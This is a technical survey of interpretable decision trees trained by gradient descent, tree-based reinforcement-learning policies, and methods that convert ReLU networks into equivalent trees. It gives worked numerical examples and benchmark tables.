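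Trees can also work directly on the named attributes, or concepts. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses such a tree to choose a robot's actions in tasks such as heating bread and making coffee. Each decision follows a short chain of rules, whereas a linear model given the same concepts needed 7 to 15 of them to complete the tasks as reliably as before. *WISE* (2025) uses a separate tree for each class to find the shortest series of concepts that distinguishes that class from the others. These trees guide the explanations written by a model that takes both pictures and text, but they do not replace its internal computation.

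Named concepts help only if the model can recognize them in a picture. In tests by Mesabah and colleagues, GPT-4o was worse at recognizing traits in pictures than at recalling them from a class's name. The gap was wider for the other two models, at 12.6 and 13.8 points. The traffic-sign tree in *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025), an earlier study of the same approach, is up to 16 levels deep, which gives such errors many chances to affect the result.

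*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree to classify some images and passes difficult ones to an opaque network. It starts from a concept bottleneck model, in which one network predicts named concepts from the pixels and a second model, often another neural network, uses only those concepts to choose the class. The paper replaces the second model with a tree of depth 8 that uses 112 yes-or-no concepts about birds. When the tree classified 57% of the photographs, the combination was as accurate as a concept bottleneck model that uses the concepts' probabilities.

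For those photographs, the tree provides a single path of named tests, which no ProtoTree can provide. However, people must first label the concepts in the training data, and the path doesn't explain how the first network detected a concept. The opaque network handles the other 43% of the photographs and provides no path.

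## Trees with hard splits trained by gradient descent

Most of the gradient-trained trees described so far use soft routing, at least during training. Getting a single readable path then requires hardening the tree, which can reduce its accuracy. GradTree, the method at the center of Marton's thesis, keeps every split hard and axis-aligned throughout training. It produces an ordinary decision tree like those CART grows, but gradient descent adjusts all its features, thresholds and leaves together.

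### A table with room for every feature

GradTree uses two tables, each with one row per inner node, so that gradient descent can choose features as well as thresholds. The first table holds a score for every feature, and the node tests the feature with the highest score. The second holds a separate threshold for every feature. In the credit example, a node might store a threshold of 10,000 for balance and 30 for age. If training raises the score for age above the score for balance, the node starts testing whether the customer is at least 30. If the node had only one threshold, it would compare the customer's age with 10,000, a value meant for balance.

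During training the tree is complete, so a tree of depth D has 2ᴰ − 1 inner nodes and 2ᴰ leaves. Each leaf holds a score for every class. With n features and c classes, gradient descent has to adjust

2n(2ᴰ − 1) + c · 2ᴰ

numbers. For a depth of 10, 100 features and two classes, that is 206,648 numbers, although the finished tree needs only 1,023 features, 1,023 thresholds and 1,024 answers. GradTree drops the unused entries after training and removes branches that no training example reaches. Because the tables double in size with each level, Marton puts the practical limit at a depth of about 10.

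### One node, forward and backward

Suppose a node tests whether a feature is greater than 4.8, and an example has a value of 5. The difference is z = 0.2, which the sigmoid function turns into σ(0.2) = 0.55. In the forward pass, which computes the prediction, GradTree rounds this to 1, so the example takes only the "yes" branch.

The true derivative of this output is zero, as at any hard split. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, GradTree ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the sigmoid, 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. This device is the straight-through estimator, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2013. In code it takes one line:

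s = σ(z) + c, where c = round(σ(z)) − σ(z).

Here s = 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, so the prediction uses a hard choice. But because the program treats c as a constant, the derivative of s is the derivative of σ(z) alone.

The substitute gradient can move a threshold that ordinary gradient descent would not change. Suppose the leaf on the "yes" branch gives the correct class a probability of 0.27 and the other leaf gives it 0.73. The substitute derivative of the loss with respect to the threshold is −0.36, so gradient descent raises the threshold. With a step size of 0.1 and everything else fixed, the threshold passes 5 after six steps. The loss stays at 1.31 for the first five steps and drops to 0.31 on the sixth, when the example switches branches.

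GradTree chooses features in the same way. A function called entmax turns each node's feature scores into probabilities, many of them exactly zero. The forward pass uses only the most probable feature, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the probabilities.

Gradient descent works less well for choosing which feature to split on. Marton notes that the gradient can show that the current feature is unsuitable but is a poor guide to which feature should replace it, so finding a good one often takes trial and error. This is partly because only the selected feature's threshold receives a gradient, so the thresholds for the alternatives may be far from their best values when the method compares them.

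Other researchers handle such discrete choices by adding random noise during training or by hardening the choice gradually. In Marton's comparison on two-class data, the straight-through estimator scored 0.771 on average, compared with 0.759 for gradual hardening and 0.569 for noise. On data with more than two classes, gradual hardening scored about ten points lower than the straight-through estimator.

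### When the substitute gradient is wrong

The straight-through estimator is biased because the backward pass uses the gradient of a different function from the one that makes the prediction. The estimated gradient can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose a regression tree should predict 10 for an example. The example reaches a leaf that predicts 12, and the leaf on the other branch predicts 0. The current leaf is better, with a squared error of 4 rather than 100. But the backward pass treats the prediction as a weighted average of the two leaves, which would equal 10 with about 83% of the weight on the current leaf. Gradient descent therefore pushes the example toward the leaf that predicts 0.

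*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) describes a related problem in regression trees with a small model in each leaf. If training uses a straight-through choice among all the leaves, only the chosen leaf's model learns from an example. The other leaves start with a high error on that example because their models have never trained on it, so the tree keeps choosing the same leaf and many others stay almost unused.

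Their method, DTSemNet, avoids the mismatch for classification by rewriting a hard oblique tree as a network that computes the same answers. It relies on ReLU, a standard function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A tree with two splits and three leaves is enough to show how such a network can work. Suppose the weighted sum at the root is a = 2, so the example takes the "yes" branch. The weighted sum at the next split is b = −0.5, so it takes the "no" branch there. Each leaf gets a score:

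| Leaf | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) | 2.0 |
| Yes, no | ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) | 2.5 |
| No | ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b) | 0.5 |

Except in ties, the leaf that the hard tree reaches has the highest score, because its score adds up the absolute values of all the weighted sums in the tree, while every other leaf's score leaves out at least one. The scores change smoothly with the split weights almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can train the weights, and the tree doesn't need to be converted afterward.

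In regression, the model in the selected leaf makes the prediction, and here again, selecting a single leaf gives the splits no useful gradient. Panda and colleagues start by combining the predictions of the k highest-scoring leaves, with k at least 2, and gradually reduce k to 1. The forward and backward passes match at every stage, but the overall model changes between stages, and the splits must be learned before k reaches 1. The tree is hard only at the end, much like a soft tree that is hardened gradually.

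The results support their diagnosis. DTSemNet was the most accurate method on every classification dataset they tried, ahead of CART, an evolutionary search, a straight-through method and tree alternating optimization (the approach Hada and colleagues used). In regression, their earlier version with a straight-through estimator did worse than alternating optimization on 60% of the benchmarks. The new version did better on 80%, by 3% on average. But every split in DTSemNet is oblique, and so usually hard to read.

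### GradTree against CART and optimal trees

Marton compared GradTree with CART and DL8.5, a solver for optimal trees, on 36 mostly small datasets. The comparison used macro F1, which scores each class on missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores with equal weight.

| | GradTree | CART | DL8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean macro F1, 22 datasets with two classes | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.723 |
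| Mean macro F1, 14 datasets with more classes | 0.699 | 0.722 | Unfinished on one dataset |
| Mean tree size, two classes / more classes | 54 / 86 | 67 / 76 | 28 / 29 |
| Training score minus test score, two classes | 0.051 | 0.183 | 0.202 |

In a comparison of four methods on datasets with two classes, GradTree did best on 13 datasets and CART on 6. On datasets with more classes, CART did better on average, though one dataset about steel accounts for about 70% of the difference. Marton attributes GradTree's weaker results with more classes to the size of its tables, which grow with the number of features and classes. GradTree took 35 seconds per dataset on average, and CART took less than one second.

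The comparison is less fair to DL8.5. Its trees could have a depth of at most 4, and Marton had to divide every numerical feature into five ranges for it. Its scores are also the same with default and tuned settings. Van der Linden and colleagues found in 2024 that optimal trees overfitted less than greedy ones when properly tuned, so the large gap between DL8.5's training and test scores may be due more to its settings than to optimal search.

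On the 20 invented Titanic passengers, GradTree split on the fare first and, unlike CART, classified all of them correctly. But on 19 larger and harder datasets, with default settings, GradTree averaged 0.725 and CART averaged 0.749. Training all the splits together sometimes overcomes the limits of greedy search, but it doesn't reliably produce a more accurate readable tree.

Park and colleagues used the same estimator for splits with more than two branches. Each node selects one feature and learns several ordered thresholds, so one test could sort customers by age into under 25, 25 to 40, 40 to 65, and over 65. This is the gradient-trained tree that narrowly beat CART in their benchmark, and an experiment isolating the extra branches showed that they produced the gain. The method keeps each path short but makes the tree larger.

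### Hundreds of trees with a weight in every leaf

GRANDE trains an ensemble of GradTree's trees together. Each leaf holds a weight as well as a prediction. For a given input, GRANDE takes the weight of the leaf reached in each tree and applies a softmax to get each tree's share of the vote. If three trees have leaf weights of 5, 2 and 1, the first tree gets 94% of the vote. If another input reaches leaves with weights of 2, 2 and 1, the first tree's share falls to 42%. A tree can therefore specialize in the cases it handles well.

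Using many trees instead of one raised the average score on the 19 harder datasets from 0.725 to 0.793, while a random forest reached 0.762. An ensemble is also less sensitive to the instability of gradient training, where a change at the root of one tree can make all the splits below it useless. The choice of optimizer matters too, because each example provides gradients for only a small part of the tables. GRANDE scored 0.793 with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and builds on earlier steps, but only 0.463 with plain gradient descent.

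With tuned settings, GRANDE had the highest macro F1 on 10 of the 19 datasets. It averaged 0.807, compared with 0.801 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree library, and 0.792 for XGBoost. Two-thirds of its small lead over CatBoost comes from a single dataset with 540 rows, of which only about 46 belong to the rarer class. When Marton measured balanced accuracy instead, GRANDE and CatBoost were about equal. GRANDE is competitive with boosted trees, especially on small datasets, but it takes longer to train. It averaged 47 seconds, compared with 4 for CatBoost and a fraction of a second for XGBoost.

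The leaf weights sometimes make an individual prediction easy to explain. On a dataset of phishing websites, a single tree of depth 2 supplied 94% of one prediction. The tree's rule was that a site is malicious if its domain name has an added prefix or suffix. Marton chose this case as an illustration. When the weight is spread over many trees, a prediction is as hard to explain as one from any other ensemble.

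### Training trees beside an image network

GRANDE can train together with a neural network, unlike boosted trees, which don't learn by backpropagation. Marton demonstrated this on 2,298 smartphone photographs of skin lesions, each with up to 21 facts about the patient and the lesion. The task was to distinguish six conditions, three of them cancers. A convolutional network called ConvNeXt processed the photograph, another model processed the facts, and a final part combined their outputs. The scores below are balanced accuracies.

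| Model for the table | Table alone | Table and photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Residual network for tables | 52.8% | 67.6% |
| GRANDE | 67.5% | 73.5% |

The photographs alone gave 51.8%. GRANDE improved on the plain network by about the same amount with and without the photographs, so its advantage on tables carried over to the combined model. Marton didn't include boosted trees, which could have made a separate prediction from the table for the final part of the model to use.

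In this experiment, the trees sit beside the image network and never split on its features. Marton expects that splitting on them would cause trouble, because the meaning of each feature changes while the network trains. A threshold that separated the classes well at one step may be useless a few hundred steps later. Freezing the network would prevent this, but then the tree couldn't influence the features it receives, and it would still receive hundreds of unnamed ones. The diagnosis as a whole also remains hard to interpret, because it combines an ensemble with an opaque network.

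### Trees as control policies

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent such as a robot's controller by trial and error, provides a stronger reason to train a tree by gradient descent. At each step the agent observes its situation, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and gets a reward. The goal is to maximize the total reward. CART needs a fixed table of examples with correct answers, but in reinforcement learning nobody knows the correct actions in advance, and the situations the agent meets change as its policy changes.

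One solution is to train a neural network as the policy and distill it into a tree. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the best-known method. It records situations along with the network's actions and uses CART to fit a tree that predicts the actions. It gives more weight to situations where, by the network's estimates, a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. Marton notes that VIPER's trees have about 1,000 nodes and are meant more for automatic verification than for people to read.

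Marton's method, SYMPOL, trains a hard tree directly with GradTree's estimator instead of training a soft tree and then hardening it. It uses a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, in which a second model called the critic estimates future rewards during training. The critic is an ordinary neural network, but its opacity doesn't make the policy harder to read because the finished agent doesn't use it.

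Marton compared the three approaches on standard simulated tasks, using a simplified form of VIPER for distillation. Higher scores are better, including among negative scores. Tree sizes are averages over five tasks.

| Policy | Pole on a cart | Lunar lander | Pendulum | Mean nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 241 | −191 | Not a tree |
| The network distilled into a tree of depth 8 | 476 | −150 | −854 | 292 |
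| The network distilled into a tree of depth 5 | 446 | −197 | −1,251 | 60 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −124 | −310 | Not reported |
| The soft tree after hardening | 128 | −221 | −1,343 | 17 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | −57 | −323 | 51 |

Conversion lowered the lunar lander's score by 391 points when Marton distilled the network into the larger tree, and the pendulum's by more than 1,000 when the soft tree was converted to a hard one. SYMPOL has no conversion step, so a person reads the same tree that was trained. Its trees average 51 nodes, which makes them much smaller than the distilled trees of depth 8.

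SYMPOL's readable splits still reduce its performance. On the lunar lander, it scored 298 points lower than the neural network, though higher than the other trees. On small grid worlds, where the input describes which objects are nearby, the approaches' scores were much closer. Across five such tasks, SYMPOL did better than the distilled tree of depth 8 on two, about the same on two, and slightly worse on one.

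Hardening reduces performance far less on ordinary tabular data. The trees of Good and colleagues split on learned combinations of features, and replacing their soft splits with hard ones reduced average accuracy on nine datasets from 93.0% to 92.5%. Marton's policies lost more performance when hardened, partly because the conversion also reduced each weighted sum to a single feature. Small errors also accumulate in control tasks. If a tree copies 98% of a network's actions and its errors are independent, it has less than a 2% chance of copying every action in a 200-action episode. After one wrong action, the agent may reach a situation absent from the distillation data.

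Panda and colleagues found that their hard oblique trees matched neural networks on control tasks with up to 32 inputs and ten possible actions. Together with Marton's results, this suggests that hard trees can match networks on control tasks when each split can combine several features, and that much of the remaining loss in performance comes from limiting each split to one feature. But the two sets of experiments used different training setups, so they don't measure that loss directly.

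Direct training needs some care to remain stable. SYMPOL starts by updating the tree after relatively few actions, which helps it explore, then gradually collects more experience before each update, ending with 128 times as much as at the start. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. SYMPOL's tree for this task has 23 nodes on average, and its main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving.

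### A policy that ignored the goal

In a case study, Marton used a readable policy to find a fault that did not show in the training rewards. The agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. SYMPOL solved the task consistently, as did other methods.

The tree showed that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal. Its splits tested which objects were on the squares around the agent, and together they amounted to two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which made the agent follow the wall, and don't step into lava. On the training grid, the wall happened to lead to the goal. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns to act competently but pursues something other than the intended goal.

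Marton then moved the goal and the lava to random positions, and the agent got stuck, as one might have expected from reading the tree. Opaque policies failed in the same way. Marton trained SYMPOL again on these randomized grids. The new tree included tests for the goal itself, and the agent solved the grids.

Testing an opaque policy with the goal in a new place would have revealed the same fault, and that is an obvious test on such a simple grid. The tree's advantage is that it can suggest which test to run. A distilled tree might also have revealed the fault, but a reader couldn't be sure that the network it was distilled from followed the same rules. Marton's example is one small policy examined by its designer, so it doesn't show how often other people would notice such a fault, or whether they could find one in a tree with hundreds of nodes.

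### Heat pumps and bridges

Two applied studies show that how much performance is lost by making splits readable depends on the inputs. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) trains a network to control a simulated heat pump and distills it into trees with 3, 7, 15 or 31 splits. The controller has only four inputs: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. It chooses among five power levels, and its reward balances comfort against the cost of electricity. After training, each split keeps only its most heavily weighted feature, so that a homeowner could read it.

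The heat-pump study compared complete trees with trees grown one split at a time. After training each split, the method finds the leaf whose predictions differ most from the network's and divides it next. In a two-week test, the larger trees grown this way earned rewards closer to the network's than complete trees with the same number of splits did. Training was also more stable, because the upper splits stay fixed while the lower ones are trained. GradTree and SYMPOL give up that stability to train all splits together, which lets them revise an early mistake. With four familiar inputs, the heat-pump trees could become readable without a large loss of reward, but the test covered only one simulated building.

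*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* uses reinforcement learning to train a soft tree that chooses repairs for bridge elements. The tree's input is the proportion of each element in each of four conditions, which is how US inspection rules have described elements since 2022. Training lowers the tree's temperature by the same factor at each stage, so the splits harden gradually.

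A penalty on the size of the weights removes many features from the splits. If all the weights in a split shrink to nearly zero, the split sends every bridge the same way, and the method deletes it. The method also deletes branches that no bridge could reach, such as one that requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 below a split that already required x₁ + x₂ > 5. Neither deletion changes the hard tree's output, except that the first ignores any effect of the tiny weights.

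The remaining splits can still combine several proportions, as the engineers' own health indices do, whereas Marton's conversions reduced every split to one feature. On the study's artificial data, gradually hardening the splits barely reduced performance, but the trees still performed worse than a neural network.

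## Turning a trained network into a tree

Any trained network whose units use ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero, can be rewritten as a hard oblique tree with exactly the same outputs. This needs no further training, but the tree is usually far too large to read. Getting a readable tree still means approximating the network or training it differently.

### Two units, four formulas

A small network with two inputs and two hidden units computes

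f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Each unit is "on" if the sum inside it is positive and "off" otherwise, which makes it an oblique split. The tree tests x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 at the root and x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0 at both children. By the end of a path, the state of both units is known, so ReLU is no longer needed and the leaf can hold a linear formula. On the unit square, the two splits are the diagonals, and the leaves are the four triangles between them.

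| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Triangle | Formula in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Left | 0 |
| On | Off | Bottom | x₁ − x₂ |
| Off | On | Top | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| On | On | Right | 2x₁ − 1 |

At the point (0.8, 0.6), the units compute 0.2 and 0.4, so both are on. The leaf's formula gives 2(0.8) − 1 = 0.6, the same as the network's 0.2 + 0.4.

A second layer complicates the tree because each unit's split depends on which first-layer units are on. Suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(f(x) − 0.5). In the bottom triangle it tests whether x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5, in the top triangle whether x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5, and in the right triangle whether x₁ is at least 0.75. In the left triangle it is always off. This one unit therefore adds three different splits, and the tree grows from four leaves to seven.

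The same reasoning works for any number of layers. For a network with two hidden layers, the output before any final function is

W₂A₂W₁A₁W₀x,

where the W matrices hold the network's weights and each A is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. (An extra input that always equals 1 takes care of the offsets.) Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the matrices multiply out to a single set of weights. A final function, such as the one that turns class scores into probabilities, then acts on the leaf's result.

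Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, presented EC-DT, which converts ReLU classifiers exactly into trees, and a more compact, approximate method that relies partly on a standard tree-learning algorithm. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, extended the exact result to convolutional networks and presented the tree form as a source of interpretability. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, did the reverse and used networks to represent trees compactly. They showed that M units are enough for an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the branches share parameters. Converting a network of modest size can therefore produce an enormous tree.

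### How many leaves a network can have

A network with 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Most of these can't occur if there are only a few inputs. With two inputs and a single hidden layer, the boundary between on and off for each unit is a straight line across the plane. The tenth line, for example, crosses the first nine in at most nine points. Those points cut it into at most ten pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. The kth line therefore adds at most k regions, and 100 lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions.

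With d inputs, the lines become planes or hyperplanes, and the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(100, i) for i from 0 to d. It grows quickly:

| Inputs | Most regions that one layer of 100 units can make |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 10 | About 19 trillion |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Even a single path would be hard to read. It can include a test for each of the 100 units, and each test generally mixes all the input features. Below the first layer, the weights also differ from branch to branch. The leaf holds another weighted sum. The exact tree reliably meets only the first of the four conditions for reading a tree, which is that a single path leads to the prediction.

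By Rudin's argument, the exact tree could replace the network because it always agrees with it, but a reader would gain almost nothing.

### Building only the branches that data reach

Most of those regions contain no data. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm called RENTT that leaves the empty ones out of the tree. It passes a dataset through the network one layer at a time, records which on-off patterns occur, and creates nodes only for those patterns, so the tree can't have more leaves than the dataset has rows.

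The resulting tree matched its network's error or accuracy on every dataset:

| Task | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree | Accuracy of network and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | 12 | 39 | Near-perfect fit |
| Linear function of three numbers | 12 | 48 | Near-perfect fit |
| Wine, three quality grades | 12 | 68 | 92% |
| Iris, three species | 12 | 114 | 77% |
| Diabetes, yes or no | 12 | 169 | 75% |
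| Cars, four ratings | 12 | 398 | 94% |
| Forest cover, seven types | 96 | 7,638,684 | 88% |

A complete tree for 12 units would have 8,191 nodes, so these trees are far smaller, but they are still much bigger than the problems require. A linear function needs no splits and an absolute value needs only one, yet their trees have 48 and 39 nodes. Each tree has a level for every hidden unit, including those that contribute nothing useful.

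The forest table has 581,012 rows, so its tree has about 13 nodes per row. A path contains only about 100 nodes, so the tree must have more than 70,000 leaves, and the average leaf covers at most about eight rows. Nobody could read a tree this large, even though the network it comes from is tiny by current standards.

The exact tree also reproduces the network's mistakes, so it has the same 77% accuracy on the iris flowers. This is poor, since small CART trees usually exceed 90% on them.

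RENTT is far faster than EC-DT. Monke and colleagues fitted curves to the run times on three small datasets and found that EC-DT's time grew with roughly the 19th power of the number of hidden units, while RENTT's grew with a power between 1.3 and 1.5. Exponential growth measured over a short range can produce a fitted power as high as 19. For 10,000 hidden units, they extrapolate that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and EC-DT about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

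RENTT's memory use is a more serious limit. The same extrapolation gives 31 to 630 gigabytes for 10,000 units. These estimates also come from tables with at most 1,728 rows. A larger dataset could need much more memory, as the forest tree suggests, because the number of possible paths grows with the number of rows.

### New inputs and images

The pruned tree is guaranteed to be exact only for the data used to build it. A new input may produce an on-off pattern that did not occur in that data, and the tree has no path for it. RENTT can add the missing branch, but only if the original network is still in memory to supply the weights. Monke and colleagues note that one could instead remove only patterns that no input can produce. That would keep the tree exact for every input but take much more time and memory.

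The trees were built from the test data as well as the training data, so the matching accuracies don't measure how often new inputs would reach a missing branch. This could happen often on the forest data, where each leaf covers few rows.

Image networks are even harder to convert. The theory covers convolutional networks, but the current code handles only fully connected ones, and Monke and colleagues expect scaling problems on image tasks. The tree needs a separate test for every convolutional filter at every position. The first layer of the smallest adaptive neural tree for MNIST has five filters, each with 24 × 24 positions, so one path needs 2,880 tests. If a pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, comparing every pair of values within the blocks adds 4,320 more.

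Networks with smooth functions such as tanh in their hidden layers have no exact tree of this kind. RENTT can approximate a smooth function with straight pieces, but each additional piece adds a branch to every affected node.

### Reading the formula in a leaf

Monke and colleagues concede that these trees are too complex to understand directly, so they summarize a leaf by the importance of each feature. A feature's effect is its weight in the leaf's formula, and its contribution is that weight times the feature's value. At the point (0.8, 0.6) in the two-unit example, the leaf's formula is 2x₁ − 1, so x₁ has an effect of 2 and a contribution of 1.6, while both are 0 for x₂. Adding the constant −1 to the contributions gives the output, 0.6.

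This summary is exact within the region but leaves out the conditions that place the input there. In the example, x₂ appears irrelevant, but raising it above 0.8 would move the input to the top triangle, where x₂ has an effect of 1.

One can also get these weights without building a tree. Jaakkola and Lee start from the fact that a ReLU network's gradient with respect to its input is constant within each region. That gradient is the leaf's list of weights, here (2, 0), and standard software computes it directly from the network. The tree adds a record of which inputs share a region, which could help find regions with too little training data.

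Monke and colleagues treat their feature importances as the ground truth and use them to judge five common explanation methods. One is LIME, which alters an input many times at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, giving more weight to the alterations closest to the original input (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*). The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. BreakDown fixes one feature after another at its actual value and records how the average prediction changes. Shapley Effects and SAGE measure a feature's importance over a whole dataset.

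For the absolute value function, RENTT recovered the correct slopes of −1 and 1. SHAP and BreakDown matched these results once their different baselines were taken into account, while LIME's results depended on its settings.

For the linear function 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, RENTT correctly gave x₁ an effect of 4. Shapley Effects instead divide the variance of the output among the features. Variance grows with the square of a weight, so x₁ should score about 16 times as high as x₂. The reported values, 0.057 and 0.0034, fit that ratio, although Monke and colleagues call them a wide underestimate that also distorts the ratio between the features.

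On real data the differences were much larger. The average gap between RENTT and the three local methods was 153% to 549% of the typical importance in the regression tasks, and 1,696% to 10,379% in classification. Part of the gap in classification is probably due to scale, because RENTT's importances refer to class scores before the final function, which can take any value, while explanations of the final probabilities have to fit between 0 and 1. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison can favor the meaning its designers prefer.

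Monke and colleagues also ran each explanation method on both the network and its tree. The two give the same outputs on the dataset, so the explanations should match, but BreakDown's differed by more than 200% on three of the classification datasets. They attribute this to the explanation methods. The pruning may also contribute, because LIME, SHAP and BreakDown query the model on altered inputs, and the tree may have no branch for some of them.

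### Replacing only the last layers

A tree that only approximates the network can be much smaller. Hada and colleagues use their sparse oblique trees to replace only the layers after the backbone. Besides the trees for VGG16, they trained one for LeNet5 on MNIST. That tree takes 800 features from the convolutional layers as input.

| | LeNet5, MNIST | VGG16, 16 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Network's test error | 0.61% | 6.79% |
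| Tree's test error | 1.67% | 7.90% |
| Nodes in the tree | 27 | 39 |
| Fidelity implied by the two errors | 97.7% to 98.9% | 85.3% to 98.9% |

Hada and colleagues show the agreement between tree and network as a grid of predicted classes rather than a percentage, and they say the two predict the same class for almost all images. The last row gives the lowest and highest fidelity that the error rates allow. Fidelity is lowest if the two models never misclassify the same image, and highest if the tree misclassifies every image that the network does.

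The MNIST tree makes about half as many errors as Frosst and Hinton's soft tree and uses 13 splits instead of 255. But the soft tree works on raw pixels and replaces the whole network, while the MNIST tree still depends on LeNet5's convolutional layers.

The most accurate tree that Hada and colleagues report for VGG16 had 51 nodes, used 4,423 of the 8,192 features and had an error of 7.62%. Their 39-node tree used only 1,366.

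Their smaller tree with one leaf per class groups many classes by their surroundings. Fire engines, school buses, sports cars, airliners and warplanes share a branch. Goldfish are on their own, perhaps because the training photographs show them in bowls. Ships are on another branch with killer whales, coral reefs and bald eagles, which tend to appear near water or against the sky. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network might therefore misclassify an eagle standing on a road. As with the class groupings in adaptive neural trees, this is a guess about which features the network uses, based on a list of classes.

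Hada and colleagues also tested whether the tree could predict how the network would respond to changes in its features. VGG16's features are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. Suppose a split sends an image right when 2z₁ + z₂ − 3z₃ ≥ 0. If z₃ is set to zero, the sum can't be negative, and every image goes right. One can force every image into a chosen leaf by setting the appropriate features to zero along the path to that leaf and slightly raising some others.

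They then made the same changes to the features inside the original network. The network usually responded as the tree predicted and assigned nearly every image to the chosen class. This took critical changes to only about 200 of VGG16's 8,192 features, or about 40 of LeNet5's 800. Changes meant to stop the network from predicting a certain class also worked well, though they failed for some images.

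The tree and the network could have agreed on ordinary images simply because both are accurate, so this is better evidence that the tree describes the network. It also makes the tree useful to someone who wants to manipulate the network.

### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

The mimic trees take the network as it is. Tree regularization, which Mike Wu and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes the network's training so that a small tree on the original inputs can reproduce its predictions. The training loss becomes

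prediction error + λ · (average path length of the imitating tree),

where the path length is the number of nodes that an average input passes through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one network has an error of 0.10 and needs a tree with an average path of 20 nodes, while another has an error of 0.12 and needs only 5. With λ = 0.002, the totals are 0.14 and 0.13, so training prefers the second network.

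Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly, because the path length of a fitted tree changes in jumps. So the method trains a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly, so it has a gradient. As the first network's weights change, the method fits new trees and updates the estimator.

The idea resembles the tree supervision loss of neural-backed decision trees, which also adapts a network to a tree. But here the finished network still makes the predictions, and the tree is only an approximate explanation. The penalty depends on the length of the tree's paths, not on how well the tree agrees with the network, so agreement has to be measured separately for each model. The loss in accuracy depends on λ and on whether a simple rule fits the data. On images, a short tree on raw pixels would run into the problems described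 earlier, so the method suits tables and other data with meaningful features. In their survey, Li and colleagues cite l1-orthogonal regularization, another method meant to make a network easier to explain with a tree.

### A network whose splits stay straight

In an ordinary ReLU network, the boundary of a unit in a later layer bends wherever an earlier unit switches on or off. This is why the second-layer unit in the two-input example had three different boundaries. In *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) designed the deep linearly gated network, which doesn't have these bends.

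The network has two parts. The first has only linear layers and determines which units are on. Because a series of linear layers is still linear, each unit's boundary is a single hyperplane across the whole input space, however deep the unit is. The second part assigns a fixed value to every chain of units that takes one unit from each layer. The output is the sum of the values of the chains whose units are all on, and its sign determines the class. For example, if only two chains are fully on, with values of 3 and −1, the output is 2. During training, a sigmoid replaces the hard on-off choice.

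A network with four layers of 20 units therefore has just 80 hyperplanes to inspect. Banerjee and colleagues trained such a network on 30,000 points with 100 features, labeled by an oblique tree with 15 splits. They measured how far the network's hyperplanes were from the tree's, on a scale where identical hyperplanes have a distance of 0 and perpendicular ones about 1.41. Before training, the closest hyperplane to each split was at least 1.17 away. After training, every split had a hyperplane within 0.1, and 12 of the 80 were within 0.2 of the root split.

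They use this clustering to recover the tree. After training a network on all the data, they find the largest cluster of hyperplanes and make its center the root split. They divide the data at that split, train a new network on each subset, and repeat. The whole tree is therefore not extracted from one trained network. A tree with 15 splits requires 15 networks, most of them trained on small subsets of the data.

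The method was tested on data designed to make greedy search fail. As in the exclusive-or pattern, the correct first split leaves equal shares of both classes on each side. The table shows test accuracy; random guessing would get about 50%.

| Features | Gated network | Tree extracted from gated networks | ReLU network | Tree alternating optimization | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.1% | 93.1% | 90.6% | 60.3% | 57.3% |
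| 100 | 94.3% | 88.2% | 82.3% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 500 | 65.1% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 52.7% | 51.5% |

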